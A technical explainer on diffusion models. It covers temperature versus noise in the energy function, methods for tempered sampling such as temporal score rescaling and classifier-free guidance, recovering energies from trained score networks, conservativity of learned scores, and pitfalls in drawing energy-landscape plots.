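Lowering the noise in a diffusion model changes the energy function E_σ itself, because E_σ is a free energy over hidden clean points and free energies depend on temperature. If σ² were the true temperature of the noisy point, E_σ would be the same curve at every σ, just as the energy of each arrangement of a magnet's atoms stays the same when the magnet cools. But for the data −1 and +1, E_σ has no barrier until the noise variance falls below 1, and the barrier then grows as the noise falls further.

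Simulated annealing lowers the temperature of a fixed energy. Despite the similar name, annealed Langevin dynamics, the sampler from Song and Ermon's 2019 paper, lowers the noise level and keeps the temperature at 1. Each Langevin run therefore targets a different density, as *Convergence for score-based generative modeling with polynomial complexity* (2022) sets out.

Ambrogioni illustrates the lack of a "true temperature parameter" with data that do have a temperature of their own. The example is an Ising model, a simple magnet whose state y is a list of spins, each −1 or +1, that tend to line up with one another. Its log-probability is (1/2T) Σ W_jk y_j y_k plus a constant, where the sum runs over pairs of different spins, W_jk is the strength of the coupling between spins j and k, and T is the physical temperature. Suppose a diffusion model learns this distribution. Given a noisy point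 x, the clean spins have probability proportional to exp(−H), where

H = −β x·y − (1/2T) Σ W_jk y_j y_k

and β = 1/σ². In a magnet at inverse temperature β, β would multiply both terms. Here it multiplies only the coupling between the spins and the noisy point, which acts as an external magnetic field. The coupling among the spins carries its own 1/T, and the noise level has no influence on it.

A system of two spins with W = 1 shows the separate effects of σ and T. At the noisy point x = (1, 0), the second coordinate gives no direct evidence about the second spin. Summing over the four states gives a denoiser output of tanh(1/σ²) for the first spin and tanh(1/σ²)·tanh(1/T) for the second.

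| Physical temperature T | Noise variance σ² | Denoiser output, first spin | Denoiser output, second spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

Lowering the noise makes the first spin more certain, but it can never make the second spin align with the first more closely than it does in the data. T alone sets that limit. Ambrogioni concludes that the noise variance changes only how strongly the spins respond to the field, while T determines whether the magnet is in its ordered or disordered phase.

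### Cooling before the noise and cooling after it

People who use diffusion models often want a colder or hotter version of the data, such as more probable protein structures or more varied pictures. Their target is p_data^k, whose score is k times the score of p_data, so multiplying the network's output by k seems like the obvious way to sample from it.

The network learns the scores of noised densities, so the order of cooling and adding noise matters. Cooling a Gaussian of variance s² by a factor k and then adding noise of variance σ² gives variance s²/k + σ², while adding the noise first gives (s² + σ²)/k. With s = 1, k = 4 and σ = 3, the variances are 9.25 and 2.5. To sample from the cooled data distribution, a sampler needs the scores of the first density at every noise level, but multiplying the learned score by k gives the scores of the second.

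*Tempering Does Not Commute with Diffusion* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) derives the correct score for a small change of temperature. Raising k slightly above 1 changes the score at a noisy point x by an amount proportional to the gradient of ⟨log p_data(y)⟩, the average log-density of the clean points y that could have produced x. The leading part of this gradient is the matrix C(x)/σ² times the original score, where C(x) is again the covariance of the clean point given x. For Gaussian data the other parts vanish, and this one equals λ/(λ + σ²) times the score in a direction where the data have variance λ. For the data along a line, with standard deviations 2 and 0.1, noise of σ = 0.5 leaves the score with 94% of its response to cooling in the direction of the line and 4% in the direction across it.

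In their experiments on a 32-dimensional Gaussian with variances from 0.05 to 20, plain multiplication had an error 1.3 times as large as the correct response at their noise setting of 0.5. On a smooth one-dimensional density, its error shrank roughly as σ² as the noise fell, while the covariance formula's error shrank roughly as σ⁴. Even the covariance formula can fail badly when the density has two modes. At a point where the noisy observation could have come from either mode, the formula gave 11.37, while the correct response was 1.91.

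### Samplers with a temperature setting

In the additive convention, each step of the standard random sampler lowers the noise variance by a small amount Δ, moves x by Δ times the score, and adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The common "temperature" settings multiply the score by a constant a, the variance of the fresh noise by a constant b, or both.

For Gaussian data, let V be the variance of the samples at noise level σ. One step changes V by −2aVΔ/(s² + σ²) + bΔ. V = c(s² + σ²) satisfies this rule if c = b/(2a − 1), and for a > ½ the variance approaches this form when sampling starts from enough noise. At σ = 0 the samples then have variance s²b/(2a − 1), whereas a truly cooled Gaussian would have variance s²/k.

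| Method | a | b | Final variance | With k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p_data^k | | | s²/k | 0.50 s² |
| Less fresh noise | 1 | 1/k | s²/k | 0.50 s² |
| Larger score | k | 1 | s²/(2k − 1) | 0.33 s² |
| Both, with a milder score | (k + 1)/2 | 1/k | s²/k² | 0.25 s² |

Reducing the fresh noise is exact for a Gaussian, which may be part of its appeal. *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why it fails in other cases. The reduced-noise sampler is correct only if blurring p_data^k with variance σ²/k gives the same density as raising p_σ to the power k. For a Gaussian, both have variance (s² + σ²)/k. For a mixture they differ, because p_data^k changes the modes' weights before any blurring, while at high noise the modes have already merged in p_σ before it is raised to the power k. Following earlier work, Xu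 and colleagues call the method a "pseudo temperature".

Reducing the noise this way makes the samples miss modes. At high noise the score points roughly toward the mean of the data, so samples given too little fresh noise gather there and end in the central modes. When Xu and colleagues did this with k = 5 in a model of handwritten digits, 40.4% of the samples were ones and 28.7% were nines.

Protein designers still use colder sampling because it yields structures that are easier to make. In *Illuminating protein space with a programmable generative model*, Ingraham, Baranov and colleagues (2023) used their own low-temperature sampler and found too many α-helices in the output. They attribute the excess to the cold sampling, which exaggerated a preference for helices that natural proteins already have. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which presents the protein model Genie 3, describes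 another problem with reducing the noise. The samples then contain less noise than the level the network receives as input. In the Gaussian calculation, their variance differs from the expected variance by a factor of k at every step.

Multiplying the score by a constant is not generally the same as changing the temperature either. Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), cite earlier experiments in which scaling the score or reducing the noise gave blurry, low-quality images. *DiffPack* (2023), which places protein side chains, also rejects both methods and replaces the constant with a weight that varies with the noise level. *CoBit* (2026) does use a constant "score temperature" in a language model, but notes that the result need not be a power of the original sequence probability. *Capturing the Topological Phase Transition and Thermodynamics of the 2D XY Model*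 (2026), which uses a diffusion model of a two-dimensional magnet, applies temperature scaling only at the lowest noise level and calls it mathematically invalid at the others.

#### Classifier-free guidance

Blurry samples were the reason Ho and Salimans gave for guidance, which most image generators now use. The network learns two scores, one for images that match a prompt c and one for images in general. The sampler then uses

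(1 − γ) · score(x) + γ · score(x | c)

with γ above 1. If these were scores of clean densities, the target would be p(x | c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), or equivalently p(x) p(c | x)^γ. So guidance cools the probability of the prompt given the image and leaves the density of images at temperature 1.

Classifier-free guidance does not sample from that target either. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that multiplying two blurred densities does not give the same result as blurring their product. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives a Gaussian counterexample in which the random and deterministic samplers produce different distributions, neither of which is the target. Both distributions are off-centre, and the one from the deterministic sampler isn't Gaussian.

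#### Corrector steps and reweighting

Langevin dynamics at a fixed noise level σ can correctly sample a power of the density p_σ. If the drift is k times the score, the long-run distribution is proportional to p_σ^k. A sampler can therefore take some Langevin steps at each noise level before lowering σ, and its target approaches p_data^k as σ goes to 0. The intermediate targets p_σ^k are not noised versions of p_data^k. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) treats them as design choices, since only the final density has to be right.

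The guarantee holds for infinitely many small steps, but real runs take few. Xu and colleagues put the increase in computation at up to fivefold. An accept-or-reject test would remove the error caused by large steps, but it needs differences in energy, which Sjöberg and colleagues approximate by adding up the score along the path of each proposed move. The test doesn't help samples cross between distant modes.

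Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, correct the faulty sampler's output by running many samples together and giving each one a weight that builds up along its path. When the score is multiplied by k > 1, the weight grows with the squared length of the score, so samples that pass through steep regions count for more. For Gaussian data with k = 2, this increases the variance from 0.33 s² to the correct 0.50 s². Resampling according to the weights then approximates p_σ^k at each noise level, given an exact score and enough samples. In 2024, *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* still called sampling from the true cooled distribution an open problem. The remaining drawback is that the method needs a whole batch of samples, which is wasteful for someone who wants a single image.

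### Temporal Score Rescaling

Xu and colleagues gave up on the powered density and chose a target that a cheap change to the score can reach. Their method, Temporal Score Rescaling, multiplies the learned score by a factor that depends on the noise level:

r = (η s² + 1)/(η s²/k + 1)

Here η is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 1/σ² in the additive convention, and k and s are settings that the user chooses. (Xu and colleagues write σ for s.) Multiplying top and bottom by σ² gives

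r = (s² + σ²)/(s²/k + σ²)

The derivation starts from a single Gaussian with mean μ and variance s². After adding noise of variance σ², its score is −(x − μ)/(s² + σ²). The cooled Gaussian has variance s²/k, and its score after the same noise is −(x − μ)/(s²/k + σ²). The ratio of the two scores is r for every x. With the correct score at every noise level, any sampler works, including deterministic ones, which have no fresh noise to reduce. The number of network evaluations stays the same.

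| Noise level σ (s = 1, k = 4) | Factor r |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.88 |

At high noise the score barely changes, and at low noise the factor multiplying it approaches k. The setting s determines how early in sampling the change begins.

#### Why "local"

For a mixture of Gaussians with weights w_m, means μ_m and covariances Σ_m, the target is a mixture with the same weights and means but covariances Σ_m/k. Tawn and colleagues defined the same density eight years earlier as a fix for simulated tempering. Xu and colleagues call it local temperature scaling because each mode narrows as if cooled alone, and no mass moves between modes. With k = 2, modes with weights 0.8 and 0.2 keep those weights, whereas true cooling changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. The equal-weight modes of widths 1 and 0.1 should keep equal weights, whereas true cooling puts 91% of the mass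 in the narrow one.

For separated modes of equal weight and width, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the rescaled score. The error is largest at intermediate noise levels and vanishes as the modes move further apart. At low noise a single mode dominates near each point and the Gaussian formula holds, while at high noise r is close to 1 and the original score is nearly right.

Modes of unequal width are harder to handle because one value of s has to serve them all. For isolated modes and a deterministic sampler, setting k = 2 and s = 1 narrows a mode of width 1 to 0.71, as intended, but narrows a mode of width 0.1 to 0.014 instead of 0.071. With s = 0.1, the narrow mode reaches its intended width, but the wide one barely changes, ending at 0.99. The widths are unknown for real data, so in practice users tune s.

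#### Toy comparisons and results

The clearest comparison in the paper uses six equal Gaussian modes on a line, with the left three forming one class and the right three another. Xu and colleagues sharpened the distribution of one class by a factor of 10. Classifier-free guidance gave more weight to the outer modes, reduced noise gave more weight to the central ones, and rescaling kept the modes equally weighted while narrowing each one. On a two-dimensional checkerboard, reducing the noise or multiplying the score by a constant lost outlying squares, while rescaling kept them. In the digit model, rescaling with k = 5 gave clearer digits in nearly the same proportions as ordinary sampling.

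Results on larger models are more mixed. FID, in the table, measures the distance between generated and real images.

| Task and measure | Ordinary sampling | Reduced or increased noise | Temporal Score Rescaling | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Stable Diffusion 3: FID (lower is better) | 24.77 | not practical | 22.81 | 0.93 |
| Images, Stable Diffusion 2: FID | 22.81 | 19.87 | 19.57 | 0.9 |
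| Object pose: mean error in degrees | 0.444 | 0.350 | 0.356 | 7 |
| Robot manipulation: success rate, % | 81.7 | not reported | 82.8 | 1.25 |

The image models did best with k slightly below 1, which is mild heating, and Xu and colleagues think the flatter distribution restores fine detail. The settings they found on Stable Diffusion 3 also improved two other image models without further tuning, which is good evidence that the gain is real. But on Stable Diffusion 2, scaling the noise alone gave most of the same improvement, and on pose estimation it did slightly better than rescaling. The robot result is weak because the gap of 1.1 points is about one standard error with 1,500 trials per method, and the best settings were chosen afterwards. Rescaling also hurt two of the ten robot tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the robot was already poor at them, but the task that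 improved the most had a similar starting success rate of 80%.

#### When the weights should change

Local scaling is the wrong tool for sampling rare modes more often. Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026), in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, aim to do that by heating the data, with k below 1. They observe that multiplying the score by k shifts the mode weights but also spreads each mode out. In the Gaussian calculation, halving the score for data with s = 1, starting from σ = 80, gives a final variance of 9.8, whereas true heating would give 2.

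Their remedy treats each mode as a point of weight w, so at noise level σ, p_σ^k has modes with weights proportional to w^k and variance σ²/k. Evaluating the network's score at the lower noise variance kσ² and multiplying it by k restores the variance to σ² and keeps the new weights. In a test with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and k = 0.5, the target weights were 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21, and the sampler produced 0.64, 0.17 and 0.19. Treating modes as points leaves out the determinant in Tawn and colleagues' rule, so even a perfect version of the method would not sample p_data^k when modes differ in width.

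Li, Aksan and colleagues criticise Temporal Score Rescaling for inflating the variance when k is below 1. Local heating means widening each mode, so this criticism reflects a difference of aim. Their own gains on image models are small. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the effective number of distinct images in a set rose from 12.21 to 12.43, with error bars of 0.86. Heating only part of the sampling run gave a clearer result. Heating the noisiest third of the steps changed the overall composition of the images, while heating the last third changed only fine detail.

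## Getting an energy out of a trained network and plotting it

A standard diffusion network outputs a vector for each noisy point, but an energy is a single number. To get the energy, one can integrate the score along a line, follow the deterministic sampler out to pure noise, or train a network to output the energy directly.

### Adding up the score along a line

The score is the slope of log p_σ, so adding up slopes along a path gives the difference in height between its ends. For the straight line from a to b,

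log p_σ(b) − log p_σ(a) = ∫₀¹ score(a + u(b − a)) · (b − a) du

A plotting script might evaluate the network at a hundred points on the line and average the outputs. For the data set {−1, +1} at σ² = 0.25, integrating the exact score from 0 to the mode at 0.9993 gives 1.31, the same barrier height as calculating it directly.

The method gives only energy differences between points at the same noise level. It also depends on the network's output along the whole line between them, but training constrains that output only where noisy examples fall, and almost none fall between two well-separated modes.

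This matters most when the modes have unequal weights. Suppose the value +1 makes up a fraction w of the data and −1 the rest. The exact denoiser is then

denoiser(x) = tanh(x/σ² + ½ log(w/(1 − w)))

At σ = 0.2, the correct denoisers for w = 0.8 and w = 0.5 differ by more than 0.04 only within 0.1 of the centre, where about 3 noisy samples in a million land. The two valleys of −log p_σ are equally deep for w = 0.5, but one is deeper by log 4 = 1.39 for w = 0.8. A network can therefore fit its training data almost perfectly at this noise level and still get the difference in depth badly wrong.

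### Where two modes get their relative depth

The difference between 80:20 and 50:50 data is visible at higher noise. At σ = 1, the denoisers for the two datasets can differ by more than 0.04 anywhere within 2.5 of the centre, a region that contains 93% of the noisy samples. At x = 0 the correct output is 0.6 for the 80:20 data and 0 for the 50:50 data, a difference that training will easily pick up.

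In the 80:20 case, −log p_σ is higher at −1 than at +1 by 0.30 when σ = 2, by 0.99 when σ = 1 and by 1.385 when σ = 0.5. At lower σ the difference stays at 1.386. Once the bumps separate, each one changes with σ according to its own data only, and no mass passes between them. If the modes have some width, their depths keep changing as the noise falls, but the change in each depends on that mode's width and not on its weight. So the weights enter the landscape at the noise levels where the modes merge, and carry over to lower noise levels.

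*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) gives a way to compare the energies of two distant modes. The path goes up in noise from the first mode until the two have merged, moves across, and comes down into the second. Unlike a direct path across the barrier at low noise, it stays where training examples are plentiful. The method requires both the slope of −log p_σ in space and its rate of change with the noise level.

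### Following the deterministic sampler

An early way of getting a likelihood from a diffusion model also follows a path from low noise to high. Write t for the noise variance σ². The deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, so it is an ordinary differential equation and also runs backwards, from data to noise:

dx/dt = −½ score(x, t)

Points spread out as t grows. The density at a moving point falls at the rate at which its neighbours move apart, and the divergence of the velocity measures that rate. (The divergence of a vector field is the sum, over coordinates, of each component's rate of change along its own coordinate.) Following x from noise variance σ² up to a large value T therefore gives

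log p_σ(x) = log p_T(x_T) − ½ ∫ div score(x_t, t) dt

with the integral running from σ² to T. At T the data are nearly Gaussian, so the first term on the right is easy to compute.

For Gaussian data with mean 0 and variance 4, the probability flow ODE carries x = 2 to 2√26 ≈ 10.2 as the noise variance t goes from 0 to 100. The noised data then have variance 104, and their log-density at that point is −3.741. The score is −x/(4 + t), so its divergence is −1/(4 + t) and the integral term is ½ log 26 ≈ 1.629. Adding this to −3.741 gives −2.112, the log-density of the original Gaussian at x = 2.

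The divergence is the trace of the score's Jacobian J, the matrix of its first derivatives. Computing each diagonal entry separately takes one pass through the network per coordinate, which is slow in many dimensions. The usual shortcut is to draw a random vector ε, compute ε · Jε, and average over a few draws. This estimate is correct on average but noisy.

A related formula needs no divergence. It adds noise to the clean point x₀ at every level and integrates the squared error of the denoiser:

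−log p(x₀) = ⟨−log p_T(x)⟩ − ∫ (td − ⟨‖x₀ − denoiser(x)‖²⟩) dt/2t²

Here p is the density of the clean data, the averages are over noisy versions x of x₀, and the integral runs from 0 to T. Replacing the exact denoiser with an imperfect network can only raise the right-hand side on average, so it becomes an upper bound on the average of −log p. The two formulas agree if the network's scores at different noise levels are the scores of a single density blurred by different amounts. Trained networks meet this condition only approximately, and Guth and colleagues cite differences of up to 0.5 bits per dimension between estimates. For a 64 by 64 colour image, which has 12,288 dimensions, that is up to about 6,000 bits.

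Both formulas are slow. Guth and colleagues estimate that a score network needs over three hours and twenty minutes on one GPU to compute energies for 50,000 images, even with only 100 noise levels and 10 noise samples. A network that outputs the energy directly takes 12 seconds. A landscape plot needs energies at thousands of points, so this difference determines what is practical.

### Training a network that outputs the energy

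A network can have a single output U(x, t), meant to equal −log p_σ(x), and automatic differentiation then gives the score as −∇U. Training fits the gradient of U to the usual denoising target. Each training step differentiates twice, once with respect to x and once with respect to the network's parameters, which is the main reason most diffusion models don't work this way.

Guth and colleagues start from an ordinary denoising network s(x, t), whose output approximates the negative score, and define

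U(x, t) = ½ x · s(x, t)

If s is the gradient of a scalar function, and if scaling its input scales its output by the same factor, then ∇U = s exactly, so the gradient of the energy network denoises as well as s does. For Gaussian data with variance s₀², s = x/(s₀² + t) and U = ‖x‖²/(2(s₀² + t)). In practice the scaling property holds only approximately, and the gradient of U is computed directly.

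On ImageNet64, a large collection of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, this network denoised slightly better than the ordinary one at seven of nine noise levels and slightly worse at the two lowest. By contrast, Guth and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Salimans and Ho (2021) as finding that energy-based designs performed worse, and attribute the difference to the scaling property, which earlier energy networks lacked or obtained in a way that made training harder.

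#### Two losses

Fitting the slope in space at every noise level still leaves the depths of separated modes free. *Dual score matching* adds a second loss, on the slope in t. The target comes from the same argument as Tweedie's formula. For a known clean point y, the negative log-density of x is ‖x − y‖²/2t + ½d log(2πt). Differentiate with respect to t and average over the clean points that could have produced x:

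∂U/∂t = ⟨d/2t − ‖x − y‖²/2t²⟩

The average is over unknown clean points, but a least-squares fit to the value for the actual clean point converges to it, just as it does for the denoiser. The two losses for one noisy example are

space loss = ‖∇U(x, t) − (x − y)/t‖²

time loss = (∂U/∂t − d/2t + ‖x − y‖²/2t²)²

and training minimises the average of (t/d) · space loss + (t/d)² · time loss, with log t drawn uniformly from a wide range. The factors of t make both terms independent of the units of the data, and the factors of d keep them similar in size.

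To minimize the time loss, the network has to estimate, from the noisy point alone, whether the point contains more or less noise than its label t implies. The squared length of the noise is about td on average. If it is larger than that in a given example, the target is negative, meaning that the point would be more probable at a higher noise level.

The two losses determine U up to a single constant shared by all noise levels. Guth and colleagues set this constant at the highest noise level, where the density is close to a Gaussian, by shifting U so that its average there equals the Gaussian's entropy, ½d log(2πe t). Their image models cover noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 1,000 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

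#### The thousand-dimensional test

To show what the time loss adds, they drew 100,000 samples from an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. In so many dimensions, nearly all samples lie close to one of two spheres, with radii of 31.6 and 126.5. A small network supplied the parameters of an energy of the correct form, a mixture of two quadratics. They trained it once with the space loss alone and once with both losses, each time at noise variances from 0.01 to 100.

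With the space loss alone, the learned score was accurate on both spheres but the energy was wrong, and adjusting the overall constant didn't fix it. Going outward along a radius, −log p rises steeply, as r²/2, until the wide Gaussian takes over at r = 54.4, and then slowly, as r²/32. The total rise from the inner sphere to the outer one is 1,386, with about 979 before the changeover and 408 after it. A network that puts the changeover at r = 60 has the same score on both spheres, and so the same loss, but its rise is 1,688. The data can't rule this out, because no sample falls near either radius. Guth and colleagues note that the relative energy of the two components depended on the network's random initialization, so a second run would give a different answer.

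With both losses, the learned energy matched the true one. At noise variance 100, the two spheres have grown to radii of about 318 and 341 and are thick enough to overlap, so there are samples throughout the region between them. The energy difference between typical points on the two spheres is then 69. The space loss can determine that difference from data, and the time loss determines how it grows from 69 to 1,386 as the noise falls.

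#### The likelihood of images

The standard score for a density model is the average of −log p over test images, usually given in bits per dimension. On ImageNet64 the energy network scored 3.36 bits per dimension. At that rate a 64 by 64 colour image would take about 5.2 kilobytes, compared with 12.3 kilobytes uncompressed.

Other methods in Guth and colleagues' comparison score 3.40 (variational diffusion models), 3.31 (flow matching), 3.20 (neural flow diffusion models) and 2.99 (TarFlow). How the images were shrunk, how continuous densities were converted to 256 pixel levels, and the type of estimate can each change a score by about as much as the scores differ. The ranking therefore means little, and "comparable to the state of the art" is a fair description of Guth and colleagues' own result.

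A repeatability test gives a better reason to trust individual energies. Guth and colleagues split the training images into two halves, trained a network on N images from each, and compared the energies the two networks gave the same image. The energies differed widely at small N but were nearly identical at N = 100,000, although high-probability images needed more data than the rest. The two networks could still share a bias, which only a test on synthetic data with a known density can rule out.

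The match is also less precise than "nearly identical" suggests. The reported remaining error is about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which adds up to a factor of 10⁴¹ in the density for a greyscale image with 4,096 pixels. That is small compared with the differences in density between images, which span thousands of powers of ten. But getting the relative frequency of two kinds of image right to within 10% would require an error several hundred times smaller. The relative depth of two image modes on a plot is therefore not evidence of which kind of image is more common.

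The method also takes longer to train than the corresponding score network, at 120 hours on one GPU compared with 32. Guth and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a small loss implies an accurate energy. Training does not constrain the energy far from the noisy data, so it may be unreliable for unusual inputs. The density may also not integrate to exactly one.

### Does a learned score have an energy?

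An energy network has an energy by construction. Most diffusion models output an unconstrained vector field, which need not have one.

A vector field is conservative if it is the gradient of some scalar function. Integrating it between two points then gives the same result along any path. A smooth field on the whole space is conservative exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric at every point, meaning that component i changes along coordinate j at the same rate as component j changes along coordinate i. The exact score meets this condition because its Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_σ, which is symmetric.

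A rotation is a simple example of a field that is not the gradient of any energy. Suppose the noisy density of two-dimensional data is a standard Gaussian, with score (−x₁, −x₂), and a network has learned this score plus the field (−x₂, x₁), which circles the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal density, so the difference in log p_σ between them should be 0. Integrating the learned field from the first point to the second gives 0 along the two straight segments that meet at the origin, 1 along the straight line between the points and 1.57 along the quarter circle, so the plotted energy depends on the path chosen.

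#### Errors that leave the samples alone

The rotation does no harm to sampling. It moves points around circles on which the density is constant, and as many points enter each region as leave it. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On Gauge Freedom, Conservativity and Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Diffusion Models*, work out when this happens. An extra field r leaves the evolution of the density unchanged if

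div r + r · score = 0

at every point and noise level, which is the same as saying that p_σ r has zero divergence. They prove that any reasonably behaved field splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder r of this kind. The deterministic sampler is exact if and only if the gradient part is the true score.

A field does not need to be conservative to sample exactly, as Vuong and colleagues showed. For example, the true score plus a rotation does. Being conservative is not enough either, because the field can be the gradient of the wrong log-density.

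The weighting by density in this condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the noisy density is a Gaussian with variances 4 and 1 along the two axes. The circular field (−x₂, x₁) still has zero divergence, but it crosses the density's elliptical contours, so it carries points from high-density regions into low-density ones and distorts the samples. The field (−4x₂, x₁) also has zero divergence but follows the ellipses, so it is harmless. Under the ordinary textbook split into a gradient and a divergence-free part, which has no density weighting, both fields would appear harmless.

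A harmless remainder in a score network's output affects the two ways of reading an energy differently. It makes the line integral depend on the path, but the divergence integral along the deterministic sampler remains exact because the points still move in a way that carries p_σ correctly from one noise level to the next. More generally, the divergence integral always returns a proper log-density, that of the samples the deterministic sampler would produce if stopped at σ, so every trained network has an energy in this sense. However, the slope of this energy need not match the vector that the network outputs, so repeated denoising need not come to rest in the energy's valleys. Horvat and Pfister recommend conservative networks for one purpose, studying local features of the data such as the number of dimensions they fill.

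#### Measurements

How far are real networks from having an energy? Tan, Aarts and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*, measured it for a network trained on configurations of a simple field on a 128 by 128 grid. Their ratio is

R = ‖J − Jᵀ‖²/4‖J‖²

where J is the Jacobian of the learned score, Jᵀ its transpose, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. R is the share of the squared size of J that comes from its antisymmetric part. It is 0 for a conservative field and about ½ for a matrix of random entries. The full Jacobian would have 268 million entries, so they estimated R by multiplying J and its transpose by random vectors.

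R fell from about ½ in the untrained network to around 10⁻⁵ late in training. It was then highest at the lowest noise level Tan and colleagues tested, where their loss gives the score the least weight. The exact score of the clean field, which they know from physics, gave an R of 10⁻¹⁵, the limit set by rounding. They conclude that path-independent integration cannot rebuild a log-density from the learned score.

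That is strictly true, but the answer may vary a little or a lot between paths, and R alone doesn't determine how much. An R of 10⁻⁵ means that the norm of the antisymmetric part is 0.3% of the Jacobian's. Suppose the Jacobian is roughly −I/σ², as at high noise. If the antisymmetric part lies entirely in one plane, going once around a circle of radius σ in that plane changes the apparent log-density by 1.8, which would spoil a plot of shallow valleys. If it is spread evenly over all pairs of coordinates, the change is about 0.0002, which would be too small to see.

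They add that non-conservative parts don't affect their samplers, because the samplers use the score only as a drift. By Horvat and Pfister's condition, this holds exactly only if p_σ r has zero divergence, where r is the remainder. The lattice study can also remove leftover bias with an accept-or-reject test, because the clean field's energy has a known exact formula, whereas no such formula is known for photographs.

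For image models the evidence is mixed. Guth and colleagues read Salimans and Ho's experiment as showing that energy networks perform worse, while Horvat and Pfister read it as showing that requiring the network to be conservative makes little difference. Horvat and Pfister also report that Chao and colleagues (2023) found worse samples from non-conservative networks but sometimes better density estimates. Chao and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps the ordinary architecture and adds a penalty on J − Jᵀ during training.

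#### Which errors show up in samples

A network's error is the learned score minus the true one, and it can be split in the same density-weighted way. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* that the gradient part of the error is enough to bound how far the generated distribution is from the data, whereas the usual bound uses the whole error. They also prove that no strictly increasing function of the whole error is a lower bound on any such distance, so a large training loss doesn't imply bad samples.

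An illustration in the paper compares two score estimates for a mixture of several modes, both with a total squared error of about 51. The estimate whose error is all rotation, in the density-weighted sense, gives the same samples as a score with no error, while the estimate whose error is all gradient gives samples that miss some of the modes.

They then estimated the gradient part for trained networks and compared it with those networks' FID. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the rank correlations over three runs were:

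| Network size (parameters) | Correlation of FID with whole error | Correlation of FID with gradient part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.76 million | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
| 3.92 million | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| 6.27 million | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |

The advantage is clear for the smallest network but too small to distinguish from noise for the largest. On image data, the gradient part of the error fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 during training, and most of the remaining error cannot be detected from samples.

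This is compatible with the tiny R of the lattice study. R compares the antisymmetric part with the whole Jacobian, nearly all of which is correct, whereas Khelifa and colleagues compare the undetectable part with the error left after training. A field can be almost perfectly conservative while most of its small remaining error is rotation. The second comparison is more worrying for landscapes. The errors that cannot be detected from samples are the ones that make a line integral depend on its path, so good samples do not guarantee a good plot.

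### Choices behind a landscape plot

Even if the network is good enough, drawing the landscape requires choosing a noise level, an energy and its constant, and a way to reduce thousands of dimensions to two.

The number of valleys depends on the noise level σ, so a plot can't be interpreted unless σ is stated. Pixel values come in steps of 1/256, and below about σ = 0.003 the landscape begins to show the effect of this rounding. Below the lowest noise level used in training, the network's output is extrapolation.

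As for the energy, E_σ shows how far a point is from the data and −log p_σ shows relative probability. The constant matters as soon as there is more than one noise level in the figure. Line integrals leave an unknown constant at each σ, and the usual remedy is to shift every curve so that its lowest point is at 0. The data set {−1, +1} shows what this does:

| σ² | −log p_σ at the centre | −log p_σ at a mode | E_σ at the centre | E_σ at a mode |
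|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.419 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 2.226 | 0.919 | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 4.768 | 0.461 | 0.500 | 0.069 |

With the minima shifted to 0, both energies show a ridge rising between two fixed valleys as the noise falls. With the right constants, the valleys in E_σ sink while the ridge stays fixed, and in −log p_σ the valleys sink while the ridge rises. The barrier heights are the same in all these plots, but whether a valley gets deeper or a ridge gets higher depends on which energy is plotted and whether its minima are shifted to 0.

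#### Slices and projections

A slice shows the energy along a line or plane, with the other coordinates held fixed. A projection keeps one or two coordinates and integrates the density over the others, so the negative log of the result is a free energy. Projections are easy to make, because adding noise and then projecting gives the same density as projecting and then adding the same noise. A histogram of projected noisy samples is enough to estimate the projected density.

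Let the data be spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and add noise of σ = 0.2. The density is the same all the way around, so one can go from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) without crossing any barrier. A slice along the straight line between them passes through the empty centre:

| View of the same two points | Barrier in −log p_σ |
|---|---|
| Path around the circle | 0 |
| Projection onto the horizontal axis | 0.5 |
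| Straight slice through the centre | 10.0 |

The slice shows two deep valleys with a wall between them, but both valleys are parts of one circular trough. The projection also has a low barrier, because the circle runs nearly vertically at its left and right edges, so more of it projects onto each unit of horizontal distance there.

A slice can also hide a barrier. With the two data points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and σ = 0.2 again, a slice along the horizontal axis shows one smooth bowl with its bottom at the origin. But the origin is the lowest pass between the two valleys, 11.8 above them in −log p_σ. The slice crosses the pass at right angles to the route between the valleys, and in that direction a pass looks like a minimum. Projecting onto the horizontal axis would also merge the two valleys into one. Telling a minimum from a pass requires checking the curvature in every direction, for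 instance by moving slightly off the slice and following the energy downhill.

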